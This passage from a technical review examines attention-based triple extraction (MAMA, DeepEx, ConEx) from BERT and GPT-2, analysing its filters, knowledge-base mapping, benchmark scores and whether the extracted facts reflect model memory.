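ReVerb's constraints apply to relations expressed by verbs, but MAMA does not require a verb. From a sentence about "Marshall, a Tony Award-winning Broadway producer", it extracted a triple whose relation is just the comma. The comma means roughly "is" here, so this isn't a mistake. But neither of the older filters will remove a comma, because it is always contiguous and occurs with a huge number of entity pairs.

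A contiguous relation also doesn't have to be next to either entity. Wang and colleagues extracted the triple (Alexander Haig, devoted his, soldier) from a sentence that begins "Alexander Haig devoted his career to serving our country, both as a soldier". The two words of the relation are adjacent and "devoted" is next to Haig, but eight words separate "his" from "soldier".

This looseness may also weaken the frequency filter. One of the sample triples is (Fignon, during and after a stint in, The Army), about the cyclist Laurent Fignon. That exact phrase is unlikely to link ten different people and organisations. But about eight noun phrases follow it in the sentence, and if the search picks the same words for most of these, in both directions, that sentence alone can supply more than ten distinct pairs. Wang and colleagues counted pairs across the whole collection and mentioned no limit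 per sentence.

### How few phrases are left

The contiguity filter leaves attention with far fewer choices than the search suggests. Wang and colleagues don't give a count, but it is easy to work out. Suppose $m$ words lie between two entities. A contiguous phrase is fixed by its first and last word, so there are $m$ phrases of one word, $m-1$ of two words, and so on down to a single phrase of $m$ words. The total is

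$$m + (m-1) + \dots + 1 = \frac{m(m+1)}{2}$$

In "Dylan was born in Minnesota", $m = 3$ and there are six phrases: "was", "born", "in", "was born", "born in" and "was born in". A random choice would pick "born in" one time in six. A lenient judge might also accept "born" or "was born in", which would raise the chance to one in two.

| Words between the entities | Possible paths | Contiguous phrases |
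|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 32 | 15 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 55 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 210 |

(The paths include the one that goes directly from the head entity to the tail entity and finds no relation.)

The main example in the 2020 paper, "Dylan is a songwriter", leaves almost no choice of relation. spaCy includes articles in its noun chunks, so it should mark "a songwriter" as the tail entity. That leaves only "is" between the two entities, and any positive attention weights would lead to (Dylan, is, a songwriter). If "a" counted as a word between the entities, the options would be "is", "a" and "is a".

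The count also raises a question about the beam. In 2022 Wang and colleagues justified it by saying that scoring every possible sequence would be too expensive. That is true of all paths but not of the contiguous phrases, which are the only ones that can survive. Twenty words leave just 210 of them, and a program could score them all directly. If the words between the entities are $w_1, \dots, w_m$, the phrase from $w_i$ to $w_j$ has a total score of

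$$A(h, w_i) + \sum_{l=i}^{j-1} A(w_l, w_{l+1}) + A(w_j, t)$$

where $A(a,b)$ is the attention weight with $a$ as the query and $b$ as the key, $h$ is the head entity and $t$ is the tail entity. A direct search of this kind would never fill its beam with paths that the contiguity filter is going to remove, as happened with "has toured with".

The formula's first term measures how strongly the head entity attends to the start of the phrase, and the last measures how strongly the end of the phrase attends to the tail entity. The terms in between are the weights between neighbouring words. Attention heads that always attend to the next word therefore raise the totals of long phrases, whether or not those phrases express the relation.

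The weights still matter, because the search has dozens of phrases to choose from between distant entities and also uses the score to reject pairs with no relation. Wang and colleagues' 2021 system lost about three points of F1 when they replaced BERT-large with BERT-base in the search and kept everything else the same, so the choice of matrix affects the result. A comparison with equal or randomly shuffled weights, under the same three filters, would better test how much attention adds, but none of the papers on the method includes one.

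### What the cut-off removes

The matching degree is the only filter that uses the language model, so a lot depends on whether 0.005 is a demanding cut-off. One way to judge it is to imagine a model that pays equal attention to everything, a calculation that Wang and colleagues did not include. In a sentence of $n$ tokens, each attention weight is then $1/n$. A path with $s$ weights has a total of $s/n$, and dividing by $s$ gives

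$$\frac{1}{s} \cdot \frac{s}{n} = \frac{1}{n}$$

This is above 0.005 whenever $n$ is below 200, as it is in almost every ordinary sentence. In a sentence of 25 tokens, every candidate would score 0.04, eight times the cut-off, even though the weights contain no information about which words belong together.

The exact limit depends on whether "length" means the number of weights or the number of words in the triple. If it means words, a triple with one word in each position has a length of 3 but two weights, and the limit falls to about 133 tokens. For longer relations, the limit moves back towards 200.

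Real attention is uneven. A few tokens often take most of the total, which leaves many weights much smaller than $1/n$. BERT adds a marker at the start of its input and another at the end, and these markers can act as attention sinks. If they receive 0.90 of a word's attention in a sentence of 25 tokens, the other 23 tokens share the remaining 0.10, about 0.004 each, and a path with average weights no longer passes.

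Averaging the attention heads also makes the same cut-off stricter in a large model for connections that only one head picks up. If only one of the 12 heads in BERT-base's last layer connects two words, it must give the connection a weight of 0.06 to bring the mean up to 0.005. In the largest GPT-2 model, which has 25 heads per layer, the weight would have to be 0.125.

A fixed cut-off also treats short and long sentences differently. Attention spread evenly over the tokens gives a score of 0.10 in a sentence of 10 tokens and 0.02 in one of 50. Dividing by the length of the triple doesn't correct for this, because the difference comes from the length of the sentence. When MAMA compares scores across a whole collection, it therefore partly selects for triples from short sentences. Comparing each score with $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens in its sentence, would be fairer.

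These numbers make the Rolling Stone example less convincing. The quoted sentence has roughly 17 tokens, including BERT's two markers, so equal attention would give each token a weight of about 0.06. For (Rolling Stone, wrote, pop song) to fall below 0.005, the two weights on its path would have to add up to less than about 0.01. This is possible if nearly all the attention goes to attention sinks, but Wang and colleagues did not give the score or say whether the "proper threshold" in this example was the 0.005 used in their experiments.

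They did find that 0.005 worked best on their data among the cut-offs they tried. In 2022 Wang and colleagues attributed its success to the score representing the chance that a triple is true, based on what the model has stored, but the calculation doesn't support this. An attention weight is a share of one word's attention, not the probability that a statement is correct, and a low score can come from a long sentence or a strong attention sink. If the cut-off does remove bad triples, a simpler explanation is that unrelated words tend to attend to each other less.

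### Looking outside the pair

MAMA searches only the words between two entities, so it fails when the relation comes before both of them. Wang and colleagues addressed this in 2021 with a system called DeepEx. Their example is the sentence "Born in Glasgow, Fisher is a graduate of the London Opera Centre", which states the fact (Fisher, Born in, Glasgow). Only a comma separates "Glasgow" from "Fisher", so MAMA could not find "Born in" whatever the attention weights were.

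DeepEx also allows relations to the left or right of both entities. Slides by Wang and colleagues for the 2021 paper illustrate the search with an attention row for "Fisher". In that row, "is" has a weight of 0.5, "Born" has 0.2, and every other word has 0.05 or 0. With a beam size of 1, the search takes "is" and continues through "a", "graduate" and "of" to the London Opera Centre. A larger beam can also keep "Born" and continue through "in" to "Glasgow".

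In the four collections of sentences that Wang and colleagues used to test DeepEx, 10% to 21% of the correct triples had a relation to the left or right of both entities rather than between them. In the largest collection, OIE2016, the share was 16.9% (293 of 1,730 triples), with slightly more relations on the right than on the left. Limiting DeepEx to words between the entities lowered its F1 on development sentences from OIE2016 by five points.

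Even the wider search misses some relations. In the headline "Google confirms YouTube acquisition", the relation "acquisition" comes after both companies. DeepEx missed it, perhaps because spaCy treated "YouTube acquisition" as one noun phrase, which would again put the relation inside an entity.

The wider search also loses much of the filtering that the old restriction provided. For "Fisher" and "Glasgow", MAMA considers only one contiguous phrase, the comma. DeepEx adds three phrases from the two words on the left and, if every word counts, 36 from the eight words on the right. The resulting 40 phrases include the right one, but also many wrong ones. The slides list (Fisher, born in, London Opera Centre) and (Fisher, is a graduate of, Glasgow) next to the two correct triples. Both wrong triples attach a real relation from the sentence to the wrong entity.

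Attention scores alone don't reliably separate good candidate triples from bad ones, so DeepEx ranks the candidates with a second model, trained on pairs of sentences and triples. It still produces some strange triples. From "Crick received a Nobel Prize for discovering the structure of DNA", DeepEx produced (Crick, received a Nobel Prize for, the structure) but also (DNA, for discovering the structure, a Nobel Prize). The second triple has its entities in the wrong order and would make little sense even if they were swapped.

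In the 2022 paper, Wang and colleagues returned to searching only between the two entities and dropped the ranking model. They wanted to measure what the language models could do without additional training, and accepted that the search would miss any relation expressed by words outside the pair.

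## Linking the triples to a knowledge base and measuring their accuracy

The triples that pass MAMA's filters still use the words of the sentence. Wang and colleagues translated them into a database's vocabulary by entity linking, which finds the database entry for each name, and relation mapping, which finds the database relation for each relation phrase. These steps don't use the language model's attention weights, but they affect the accuracy figures because a triple counts as correct only if its translated version matches the database.

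### Entity linking

The linker starts from a dictionary that lists the Wikipedia pages each name can refer to. For "Dylan", these would include Bob Dylan and Dylan Thomas. To choose between them, it uses word embeddings, which are vectors that place words with similar meanings close together. A sentence about albums and tours should be closer to the singer than to the poet. If no candidate is similar enough, the name stays unlinked.

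A separate program replaces pronouns with the names they refer to. From a Wikipedia sentence about a chemist, MAMA extracted (She, earned a doctorate in, Technion), which became (Janina Altman, educated at, Technion).

Wang and colleagues used this linker only for Wikidata. For the 2013 TAC KBP evaluation, they linked the entities to the annotators' labels, which makes the task easier and adds information. From "Eleanor Louise Greenwich was born in Brooklyn on Oct. 23, 1940", the search produced (Eleanor Louise Greenwich, was born, Oct.), but the mapped version has the full date, 1940-10-23, so the day and year must have come from the annotation.

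In 2022 Wang and colleagues enlarged the dictionary and tested the linker on AIDA, a standard benchmark for entity linking. The linker scored 64.5, up from 28.2 for the original dictionary method, while a trained linker from 2018 scored 82.4. A triple needs both of its entities linked correctly. If 64.5 is roughly the percentage of names linked correctly, and the errors are independent, that would happen about 42% of the time (0.645² = 0.416).

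### Relation mapping

Wang and colleagues largely followed a method from the developers of Stanford OpenIE, an extractor that uses a dependency parser to cut long sentences into short clauses. The method looks for pairs of entities that appear in both the extracted triples and the knowledge graph. If "born in" often connects the same pairs as Wikidata's "place of birth", the two relations probably mean the same thing.

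A plain count of shared pairs would favour very common phrases. The 2022 paper therefore uses a score known as PMI², which also takes into account how common the phrase and the relation are. For a phrase $r$ and a knowledge graph relation $k$, it is

$$\mathrm{PMI}^2(r,k) = \log\frac{p(r,k)^2}{p(r)\,p(k)} = \log\frac{n(r,k)^2}{n(r)\,n(k)}$$

where $n(r)$ is the number of entity pairs that the phrase connects, $n(k)$ is the number that the relation connects, and $n(r,k)$ is the number they share. The $p$ values are the same counts divided by the total number of pairs, which cancels out.

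As an invented example, suppose the relation "place of birth" connects 1,000 pairs. The phrase "born in" connects 200 pairs and shares 120 of them with the relation, while a comma connects 10,000 pairs and shares 300. The comma ranks higher by the number of shared pairs, but PMI² ranks "born in" higher because the fraction inside the logarithm is 120²/(200 × 1,000) = 0.072 for "born in" and 300²/(10,000 × 1,000) = 0.009 for the comma.

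One of the authors then checked the top 15 phrases for each relation by hand and kept only the correct ones, which took about a day. The abstract of the 2020 paper nevertheless describes the method as working "without human supervision". The claim that MAMA saves labour is fair, because labelling thousands of sentences would take much longer, but the check determines which phrases can count as correct. It must also have been quick. The 2022 version of the Wikidata test has 1,156 relations, and 15 phrases for each would make 17,340, or one every 1.7 seconds over eight hours. Presumably many relations had far fewer candidates.

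The mapping also depends on human work because it learns from facts that volunteers contributed to Wikidata. The same facts are then used to check the triples. In 2022 Wang and colleagues built the mapping from 2,000 Wikipedia documents separate from the test data, but the 2020 paper does not mention such a separation.

The mapping also makes the search easier. The phrases that the 2022 paper lists for "city of birth" include "born in", "born at", "born" and "hometown", and the program removes auxiliary verbs such as "was" before looking up a phrase. In "Dylan was born in Minnesota", four of the six contiguous phrases between the entities ("born", "was born", "born in" and "was born in") would therefore lead to a birthplace relation, so a random choice would succeed two times in three.

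### Good and odd mapped triples

Wang and colleagues printed the output for randomly chosen sentences. These examples come from BERT-large on TAC KBP:

| Triple from the search | Mapped fact |
|---|---|
| (Clifton, attended, Howard University) | (Lucille Clifton, schools attended, Howard University) |
| (Laurent Patrick Fignon, was born in, Paris) | (Laurent Fignon, city of birth, Paris) |
| (Blake Edwards, ",", writer) | (Blake Edwards, title, writer) |
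| (The Swiss Bankers Association, ",", Patrick Odier) | (Swiss Bankers Association, top members or employees, Patrick Odier) |
| (Arcandor, ",", Karstadtquelle) | (Arcandor, alternate names, KarstadtQuelle) |
| (Rosoboronexport, head of, Anatoly Isaikin) | (Rosoboronexport, top members or employees, Anatoly Isaikin) |
| (His Release, exile, India) | (Girija Prasad Koirala, countries of residence, India) |
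| (Anderson, is survived by his sons, Lee) | (Sparky Anderson, children, Albert) |

The comma stands for three different relations here, and for a fourth, "children", elsewhere in the same sample. The comma alone can't determine which relation is right, but the mapping also uses the types of the entities. A comma between a person and an occupation can become "title", and one between an organisation and a person can become "top members or employees". Entity types don't settle the Arcandor example, because both entities are companies and one could just as well own the other. In the phrase "KarstadtQuelle, as Arcandor was then known", most of the words that state the relation come after both names, where MAMA doesn't search.

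Entity types probably also explain why the Rosoboronexport example is mapped to a correct fact. The right-to-left search produces some reversed triples, including this one, in which the arms exporter is the head of a man. The mapping corrects the order because only a person can be a top employee of a company.

In the last two rows, the mapping changed the entities. The program linked "His Release", which is not a person, to the Nepali politician Koirala. For Anderson, who had sons called Lee and Albert, the program chose the wrong son for the triple, but the mapped fact is still true.

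The Wikidata samples also contain some guesses. The program mapped (Juan Bautista Azopardo, was born in, Malta) to Maltese citizenship, which the sentence does not state. A faulty sentence splitter cut another sentence to "He moved to Sta.", and the program still mapped it to membership in the basketball team Sta. Lucia Realtors.

Nearly all the mapped facts in the BERT-large sample are true, but the official scorer rejected 38% of that model's mapped triples on TAC KBP. The sample therefore makes the output look better than it was.

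### Scores against the two databases

For TAC KBP, Wang and colleagues ran MAMA over 3.9 million documents and used the evaluation's official scorer. They applied the same mapping procedure to triples from Stanford OpenIE and OpenIE 5.1, another extractor based on grammatical patterns. F1 combines precision $P$ (the share of returned facts that are correct) and recall $R$ (the share of correct facts found) as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is closer to the lower of the two.

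| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenIE 5.1 | 57.0 | 14.5 | 23.2 |
| Stanford OpenIE | 61.6 | 17.4 | 27.1 |
| MAMA, smallest GPT-2 | 61.6 | 18.2 | 28.1 |
| MAMA, BERT-base | 61.6 | 18.8 | 28.8 |
| MAMA, BERT-large | 61.7 | 19.0 | 29.1 |
| MAMA, GPT-2 XL (the largest) | 62.7 | 19.5 | 29.7 |

All the MAMA versions beat both extractors, but the differences are small. The official assessment contains 2,383 correct facts. If recall is a share of these, MAMA with GPT-2 XL found about 464, roughly 50 more than Stanford OpenIE's 413. The largest GPT-2 model found about 30 more facts than the smallest, which Wang and colleagues attributed to larger models storing more knowledge. They did not mention removing the query entities used for tuning from the final test.

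The Wikidata test was much larger, with 27.4 million facts as the answer key and all of English Wikipedia as the text. The search took about 48 hours with BERT-large and 96 hours with GPT-2 XL, on 20 servers with four GPUs each. GPT-2 XL reached an F1 of 22.4, BERT-large 21.2 and Stanford OpenIE 16.8. GPT-2 XL's recall was low, at 17.4%, partly because Wikidata contains facts that Wikipedia doesn't state.

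In the 2022 paper, GPT-2 XL's score on Wikidata rose to 24.4, while Stanford OpenIE's stayed at 16.8. Wang and colleagues had by then improved the linker and rebuilt the relation mapping. Stanford OpenIE's triples go through the same steps, so its score should have changed too, and the team may not have rescored it. IMoJIE, a trained extractor they added in 2022, is a safer comparison, with a score of 21.3.

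The new answer key, unlike the old one, counted a relation as a correct extraction if Wikidata had it between two linked entities mentioned in the same sentence, even if the sentence didn't state it. An annotator checked 100 of these matches and found 93% accurate. But the same linker built the key and linked the extracted triples, so it could confuse the same two people in both, and the triple would still count as correct.

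### Where the errors come from

Many extracted triples have no counterpart in Wikidata's vocabulary. Wang and colleagues kept these as "unmapped" facts and presented them as an advantage, since they could extend the database. They judged the unmapped triples from 100 documents by hand and found that 35.3% were true. Of the true ones, 83.2% were partly mapped. For example, Wikidata had entries for both Dylan and the Grateful Dead but no suitable relation to express that they toured together. Because almost two thirds of the unmapped triples were false, they would need a lot of checking before being added to a database.

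They also examined the errors among the mapped triples:

| Cause | Share of errors, mapped triples | Share of false triples, unmapped |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entities from spaCy | 33.1% | 45.5% |
| Missing relation mapping | 18.3% | 4.5% |
| Wrong or missing entity link | not listed | 9.1% |
| Correct fact that Wikidata lacks | 23.8% | not applicable |
| The rest, mostly bad relation phrases | 24.8% | 40.9% |

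(The last row is what remains after subtracting the other figures from 100%.)

The official precision is too low because it counts correct facts that Wikidata lacks, such as Dylan having lived in Nashville, as errors. GPT-2 XL had a precision of 31.3% on Wikidata, so 68.7% of its mapped triples counted as errors. If 23.8% of those were correct, precision would rise by 16.3 points to about 48%, and about half of the mapped triples would still be wrong.

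In both analyses, spaCy caused more errors than any other source that Wang and colleagues identified, which supports their view that better entity detection would help. But among the unmapped triples, bad relation phrases from the attention search caused almost as many. An example is (Dylan, made, his breakthrough), which conveys very little.

The 2020 and 2022 papers give the same figures for mapped triples, 33.1%, 18.3% and 23.8%, both for 100 Wikidata documents. The 2020 paper attributes them to GPT-2 XL and the 2022 paper to BERT-large. Two models with different outputs are very unlikely to produce three identical percentages, especially after changes to the linker and the mapping. Wang and colleagues probably reused one analysis and named the wrong model in one of the papers. The percentages may well be right for one model, but they are not two independent results.

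### The same search on hand-labelled sentences

The database tests measure the whole pipeline, including the linker and the mapping. A more direct test of extraction compares the triples with those that people have written down for the same sentences. In 2022 Wang and colleagues did this with two data sets, CaRB (641 sentences, with triples by crowd workers) and Re-OIE2016 (595 sentences). Both use sentences from an older data set, OIE2016. The table gives F1 on these and on the 2022 versions of the database tests:

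| System | CaRB | Re-OIE2016 | TAC KBP | Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention search, BERT-large | 21.2 | 34.1 | 29.1 | 24.0 |
| Attention search, GPT-2 XL | 22.7 | 35.0 | 29.7 | 24.4 |
| Stanford OpenIE | 23.0 | 16.7 | 27.1 | 16.8 |
| OpenIE5 (patterns) | 48.0 | 67.9 | 23.2 | 18.6 |
| RnnOIE (trained) | 46.7 | 78.7 | 22.6 | 20.7 |
| IMoJIE (trained) | 53.5 | 76.2 | 23.8 | 21.3 |
| OpenIE6 (trained) | 54.0 | 76.7 | 23.9 | 20.3 |
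| Multi²OIE (trained) | 52.3 | 83.9 | – | – |

The attention search scores less than half as high as the best trained systems on both hand-labelled sets, but it beats every other system tested on the databases. Stanford OpenIE follows a similar pattern, scoring lowest of the other systems in the table on CaRB and highest on TAC KBP.

One likely reason is the length of the entities. According to Wang and colleagues' 2021 paper, the entities that people marked in the older OIE2016 data average 5.4 words, while MAMA's average 2.6. Short noun chunks are better suited to a database, where an entity has to match a name, while longer phrases fit the hand-labelled sets better. Wang and colleagues said OpenIE 5.1 did poorly on TAC KBP because it added extra words to the tail entity. The trained systems probably have the same problem, in which case their low scores on the databases come largely from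 the format of their output, not from missing what the sentence states.

Wang and colleagues also tuned the systems on different tests. They kept the attention search's TAC KBP settings for every test, but chose the other systems' confidence thresholds on Re-OIE2016 and applied them to the databases. This could partly explain the attention search's 2.6-point lead on TAC KBP, but its deficits of 31 points on CaRB and 49 on Re-OIE2016 are much too large for tuning to explain.

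Wang and colleagues suggested three reasons for the low scores on hand-labelled sentences. The first was that the rival systems had human help, either labelled training data or handwritten patterns. This explains only part of the gap. ClausIE, which applies rules to the grammatical structure of clauses, scored 44.9 on CaRB without learning from any labelled triples. The attention search also gets some human help, from spaCy's parser and the two ReVerb rules. If training were the main advantage, the trained systems should have kept that advantage on TAC KBP.

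They also attributed some errors to their own system. About 30% of the errors in finding entities came from spaCy, and the search misses any relation that isn't between the two entities. GPT-2 XL found 43% of the correct triples on Re-OIE2016. This limit on the search can account for at most 17 of the 57 percentage points missing, because about 83% of the correct triples have their relation between the entities. It also doesn't explain why only 29% of the triples the search returned were correct.

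The remaining reason was that these benchmarks test extraction in general, and the search needs an additional component, such as a ranking model, to pick out the information of interest. This explanation fits the evidence best, since Wang and colleagues had already built such a component for DeepEx. It is also a substantial concession, because the matching degree was supposed to separate good triples from bad ones.

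The ranking of BERT and GPT-2 depends on the benchmark, and stored knowledge alone doesn't easily explain this either. On both databases, BERT scored higher than GPT-2 models of similar size, and Wang and colleagues concluded that BERT's training task is better for recovering information. On CaRB, however, the smallest GPT-2 scored 21.3 and BERT-base scored 19.7. Larger models scored higher within each family, but on CaRB the gain from the smallest to the largest GPT-2 was only 1.4 points.

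### DeepEx and its trained ranker

DeepEx's ranker chooses among the candidates from the attention search. Wang and colleagues trained it on T-REx, the data set that Chizhikova and colleagues later used. T-REx pairs 11 million triples with 6.2 million sentences. Wang and colleagues removed triples that had no relation phrase or overlapped with one of their tests, which left about 4 million pairs for training.

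The ranker is a BERT-base model that turns a sentence and a triple into vectors. During training, it sees a batch of $N$ matching pairs and learns to tell the true pairs from all the other combinations. With the batch size of 8 that Wang and colleagues used, there are 64 combinations, 8 true and 56 false. If $u_i$ is the vector for sentence $i$, $v_i$ is the vector for its triple, and $s(u,v)$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, the loss for pair $i$ is

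$$\ell_i = -\frac{1}{2}\left[\log\frac{e^{s(u_i,v_i)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{s(u_i,v_k)}} + \log\frac{e^{s(u_i,v_i)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{s(u_k,v_i)}}\right]$$

The first fraction compares the correct triple with the other triples for the same sentence. The second compares the correct sentence with the other sentences for the same triple. Training lowers the loss by making the vectors of true pairs more similar and those of false pairs less similar.

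Wang and colleagues reported almost perfect accuracy for the ranker in a separate test, but the test was easy. The wrong triple always came from a different sentence, so matching the names would usually be enough to identify the right one. In DeepEx, the ranker has to choose between triples from the same sentence, such as (Fisher, born in, Glasgow) and (Fisher, born in, London Opera Centre).

The ablation, in which they removed or replaced one part of DeepEx at a time, gives better evidence. They ran it on the development sentences of OIE2016:

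| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DeepEx | 70.9 | 73.8 | 72.3 |
| BERT-base for the search instead of BERT-large | 71.9 | 66.7 | 69.2 |
| Candidates from RnnOIE, with the ranker | 72.2 | 60.8 | 66.0 |
| RnnOIE alone | 70.0 | 66.8 | 68.3 |
| Attention search without the ranker | 39.6 | 38.1 | 38.8 |

Without the ranker, DeepEx's F1 drops by 33.5 points. Replacing the attention search with RnnOIE, an extractor trained on labelled sentences, lowers it by only 6.3 points. So most of DeepEx's accuracy depends on the ranker, and another source of candidates can work nearly as well as the attention search.

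The attention search gives the ranker better candidates than RnnOIE does, mainly because they include the correct triple more often. Applying the ranker to RnnOIE's triples makes the results slightly worse, raising precision a little but lowering recall by six points. RnnOIE was trained on the OIE2016 training sentences and already selected its triples well, so the second selection removed too many good ones.

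But a search can produce good candidates simply because it produces many. Wang and colleagues could have tested how much the attention weights matter here by giving the ranker every contiguous phrase between and around the two entities, or a random selection of those phrases, but they did not include this comparison.

Wang and colleagues call DeepEx "zero-shot" because they did not train it on labelled sentences from the benchmarks. The language model that runs the search is frozen, but the ranker was trained on 4 million examples of sentences paired with facts. By comparison, the largest training set for open information extraction that they mention has 3,200 sentences. They also used the OIE2016 development sentences to decide how many triples to keep. "Zero-shot" is still a reasonable description of how DeepEx transfers to new data sets, but because part of the system was trained to match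 facts to text, its scores can't show what is in the attention weights of a frozen model.

### How lenient the scoring is

On the OIE2016 test sentences, DeepEx reached an F1 of 72.6, compared with 36.6 for MAMA and 67.0 for RnnOIE. On three smaller sets of mostly news sentences, DeepEx scored between 85.5 and 91.2, and MAMA scored between 32.9 and 54.3. Wang and colleagues used the OIE2016 scorer for all four sets.

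That scorer is lenient. According to *Leveraging Linguistically Enhanced Embeddings for Open Information Extraction* (2024), the scorer joins each triple into a sentence and counts matching words, while the CaRB scorer compares relations with relations and entities with entities. Suppose the correct triple is (Fisher, born in, Glasgow) and a system returns (Glasgow, born in, Fisher). A scorer that ignores position matches all four words, while one that checks each position separately matches only "born" and "in".

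The examples from DeepEx suggest that this matters. DeepEx scored 88.5 on PENN, the smallest set. It produced (Sulka, operates a total of, the U.S) and (A spokeswoman, said, the U.S) from a sentence in which a spokeswoman said that Sulka operates seven stores in the US and overseas. Its entities also average only 2.3 words, compared with 5.4 in the OIE2016 answers, so a scorer that required all the words would give it credit for less than half of a typical entity.

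CaRB's scorer is stricter but still lenient in some ways. According to *A Survey on Neural Open Information Extraction* (2022), it calculates precision by matching each extracted triple with a different correct triple, starting with the best match, and averaging the match scores. For recall, it can match one extracted triple with several correct ones, so a system doesn't lose points for combining two facts in one long triple.

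Stricter scoring has been tried on the attention search, but not on DeepEx. In 2021 Wang and colleagues left the stricter benchmark, CaRB, for future work, and in 2022 they used it only on the search without the ranker. With BERT-large, the search scored 21.2 on CaRB, compared with 36.6 for MAMA with the same model under the OIE2016 scorer. CaRB also uses different reference answers, so the drop doesn't measure only the OIE2016 scorer's leniency.

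Even CaRB may overstate accuracy. *BenchIE* (2021) introduced a test that scores whole facts instead of individual words. For seven extractors on English sentences, recall was 0.13 to 0.68 lower than under CaRB, and precision was 0.02 to 0.24 lower. One system's recall fell from 0.70 to 0.02. Wang and colleagues did not use this test in 2022, so we don't know how the attention search or DeepEx would score on it.

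### Detecting biomedical relations with a frozen model

More recent work has applied attention weights to a simpler question, whether a sentence states any relation between two given entities. In *Reduction of Supervision for Biomedical Knowledge Discovery*, Theodoropoulos, Coman and colleagues (2025) used a frozen BiomedBERT, a BERT model trained on medical abstracts, for their attention methods. They also trained separate classifiers in which BiomedBERT's last layer could change, so those results don't come from a frozen model.

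Their methods look for words that both entities attend to. They average the attention heads in layer 10 or 11 and take the attention weights from each entity to every token. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the weights from the two entities to token $i$, the token's importance for the pair is

$$L_i = \frac{a_i b_i}{\sum_j a_j b_j}$$

For example, if one entity gives three tokens weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the products are 0.30, 0.12 and 0.01. Dividing by their total gives 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02. The best of the methods, ConEx, measures how far these numbers are from an even spread over the $n$ tokens:

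$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i \log(n L_i)$$

This is zero if all tokens are equally important and grows as the importance concentrates on a few. ConEx reports a relation if $D$ reaches a threshold. Unlike MAMA, it doesn't return the words of the relation.

Theodoropoulos and colleagues tested ConEx on sentences about Rett syndrome (ReDReS), Alzheimer's disease (ReDAD), genes and diseases (GAD) and protein interactions (BioInfer). They compared it with a fully trained model and with a rule that looks for a verb on the grammatical path between the two entities. ConEx beat the rule on all four datasets.

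However, there is an even simpler comparison, which they didn't include. A program that always answers "yes" has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of related pairs, $p$, so its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$. The shares that they report for each data set are enough to calculate it:

| Data set | Related pairs | Always "yes" | Grammar rule | ConEx | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDReS | 63.0% | 77.3 | 68.9 | 77.3 | 90.3 |
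| ReDAD | 64.2% | 78.2 | 67.5 | 80.1 | 91.0 |
| GAD (test sentences) | 52.6% | 69.0 | 63.1 | 69.4 | 82.0 |
| BioInfer | 26.2% | 41.5 | 42.4 | 45.5 | 78.2 |

ConEx is no better than always answering "yes" on ReDReS, and only slightly better on GAD. It found 98% of the related pairs on ReDReS only because it answered "yes" to almost every pair. Its precision there was 63.9%, about the same as the share of pairs that were related (63.0%). The gains on ReDAD and BioInfer are more convincing, at about two and four points. These may still be a little high, because the paper's table lists each method's best result over several thresholds and layers. A medical language model prompted with the question also stayed close to the "yes" baseline.

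The classifiers that Chizhikova and colleagues trained recovered a good deal of information about relations from attention weights, so the weak results don't mean that the weights contain little of it. Those classifiers learned from labelled examples which attention heads to use, whereas ConEx, like MAMA, averages the heads in one layer and applies a fixed threshold.

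## Testing whether a triple comes from the sentence or from the model's memory

MAMA's accuracy scores show how often its triples are correct. They don't show whether a fact came from the sentence or from the model, and claim (b) depends on that. Wang and colleagues never set out their argument for the claim in steps, but it seems to be this:

1. Pretrained models store facts about the world.
2. Attention weights come from the trained model.
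3. The search through the attention weights returns true triples.
4. Therefore, the triples are facts that the model has stored.

The first premise is true with some qualifications, the second is true, and the third holds roughly 60% of the time on TAC KBP. The conclusion doesn't follow, because nothing connects the facts in the first premise with the triples in the third. A history teacher might underline the subject, verb and object in a newspaper report about a councillor she has never heard of. She knows many facts, she uses her trained mind to choose the words, and the words state something true. But the fact about the councillor came from the newspaper, and she contributed only her knowledge of English.

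The argument also depends on the premise that if the model had not stored the fact, the search would have returned something else or given the triple a lower score. Wang and colleagues assume this when they describe the search as matching a text against the model's knowledge, but they don't test it.

### What happens with a false sentence

Bob Dylan was born in Minnesota. If MAMA is given "Dylan was born in Paris" and the attention weights follow the same pattern as in the true sentence, it returns (Dylan, born in, Paris). It can't return Minnesota, whatever the model has stored, because the search only picks words from its input, as an extractor should. Stored knowledge can therefore affect only which of the sentence's words the search picks and how high the triple scores.

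A triple's score can fall a long way before MAMA's filter removes the triple. In the 2022 example from Wang and colleagues, the weights on the path through "born in" to "Minnesota" are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, so the score, which is their average, is 0.23. If changing the ending to "Paris" halved all three weights, the score would be 0.12, still 23 times the cut-off of 0.005, and MAMA would keep the false triple. The filter would remove it only if the three weights added up to less than 0.015.

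GPT-2's attention weights have even less room to differ between the true and false sentences. GPT-2 masks later words, so the weights among the four words "Dylan was born in" are identical in both sentences. Only the weights with "Paris" or "Minnesota" as the query can differ. If the first two links on the path add up to 0.5, as in the example, the triple passes even when the third weight is zero.

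So the cut-off is a poor check against memory, at least for sentences like this one. An experiment could still test whether true and false sentences differ slightly in score.

### How much the models have stored

The main evidence for the first premise comes from LAMA, a benchmark of gap-filling tests that Petroni and colleagues introduced in 2019. Cao and colleagues asked whether BERT-large passed these tests by knowing the facts or by guessing from the wording of the prompt. They built a second data set with the same 41 Wikidata relations, but made every answer to a given relation equally common. The five most common answers to each relation cover an average of 48% of the questions in LAMA and 8% in the new set.

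BERT's answers hardly changed. Its five most common answers made up 58% of its predictions on LAMA and 52% on the new set, and its accuracy fell from 30.4% to 16.5%. Cao and colleagues also hid the person's name, leaving only "was born in" with a gap on either side. For more than half of the relations, the predictions from these prompts correlated above 0.6 with those from the full prompts. They called this "guided guessing" because the prompt makes some answers likely and the name moderately influences which one BERT gives.

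Guessing also explains why some odd prompts do well. For the relation "work location", the prompt "x used to work in y" scored 11%, while "x was born in y" scored 40%. The second prompt is about the wrong relation, but it makes BERT more likely to predict cities that are common answers in the data. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) lists other shortcuts, including names that make the answer easy to guess, and notes that models answer inconsistently when a question is reworded.

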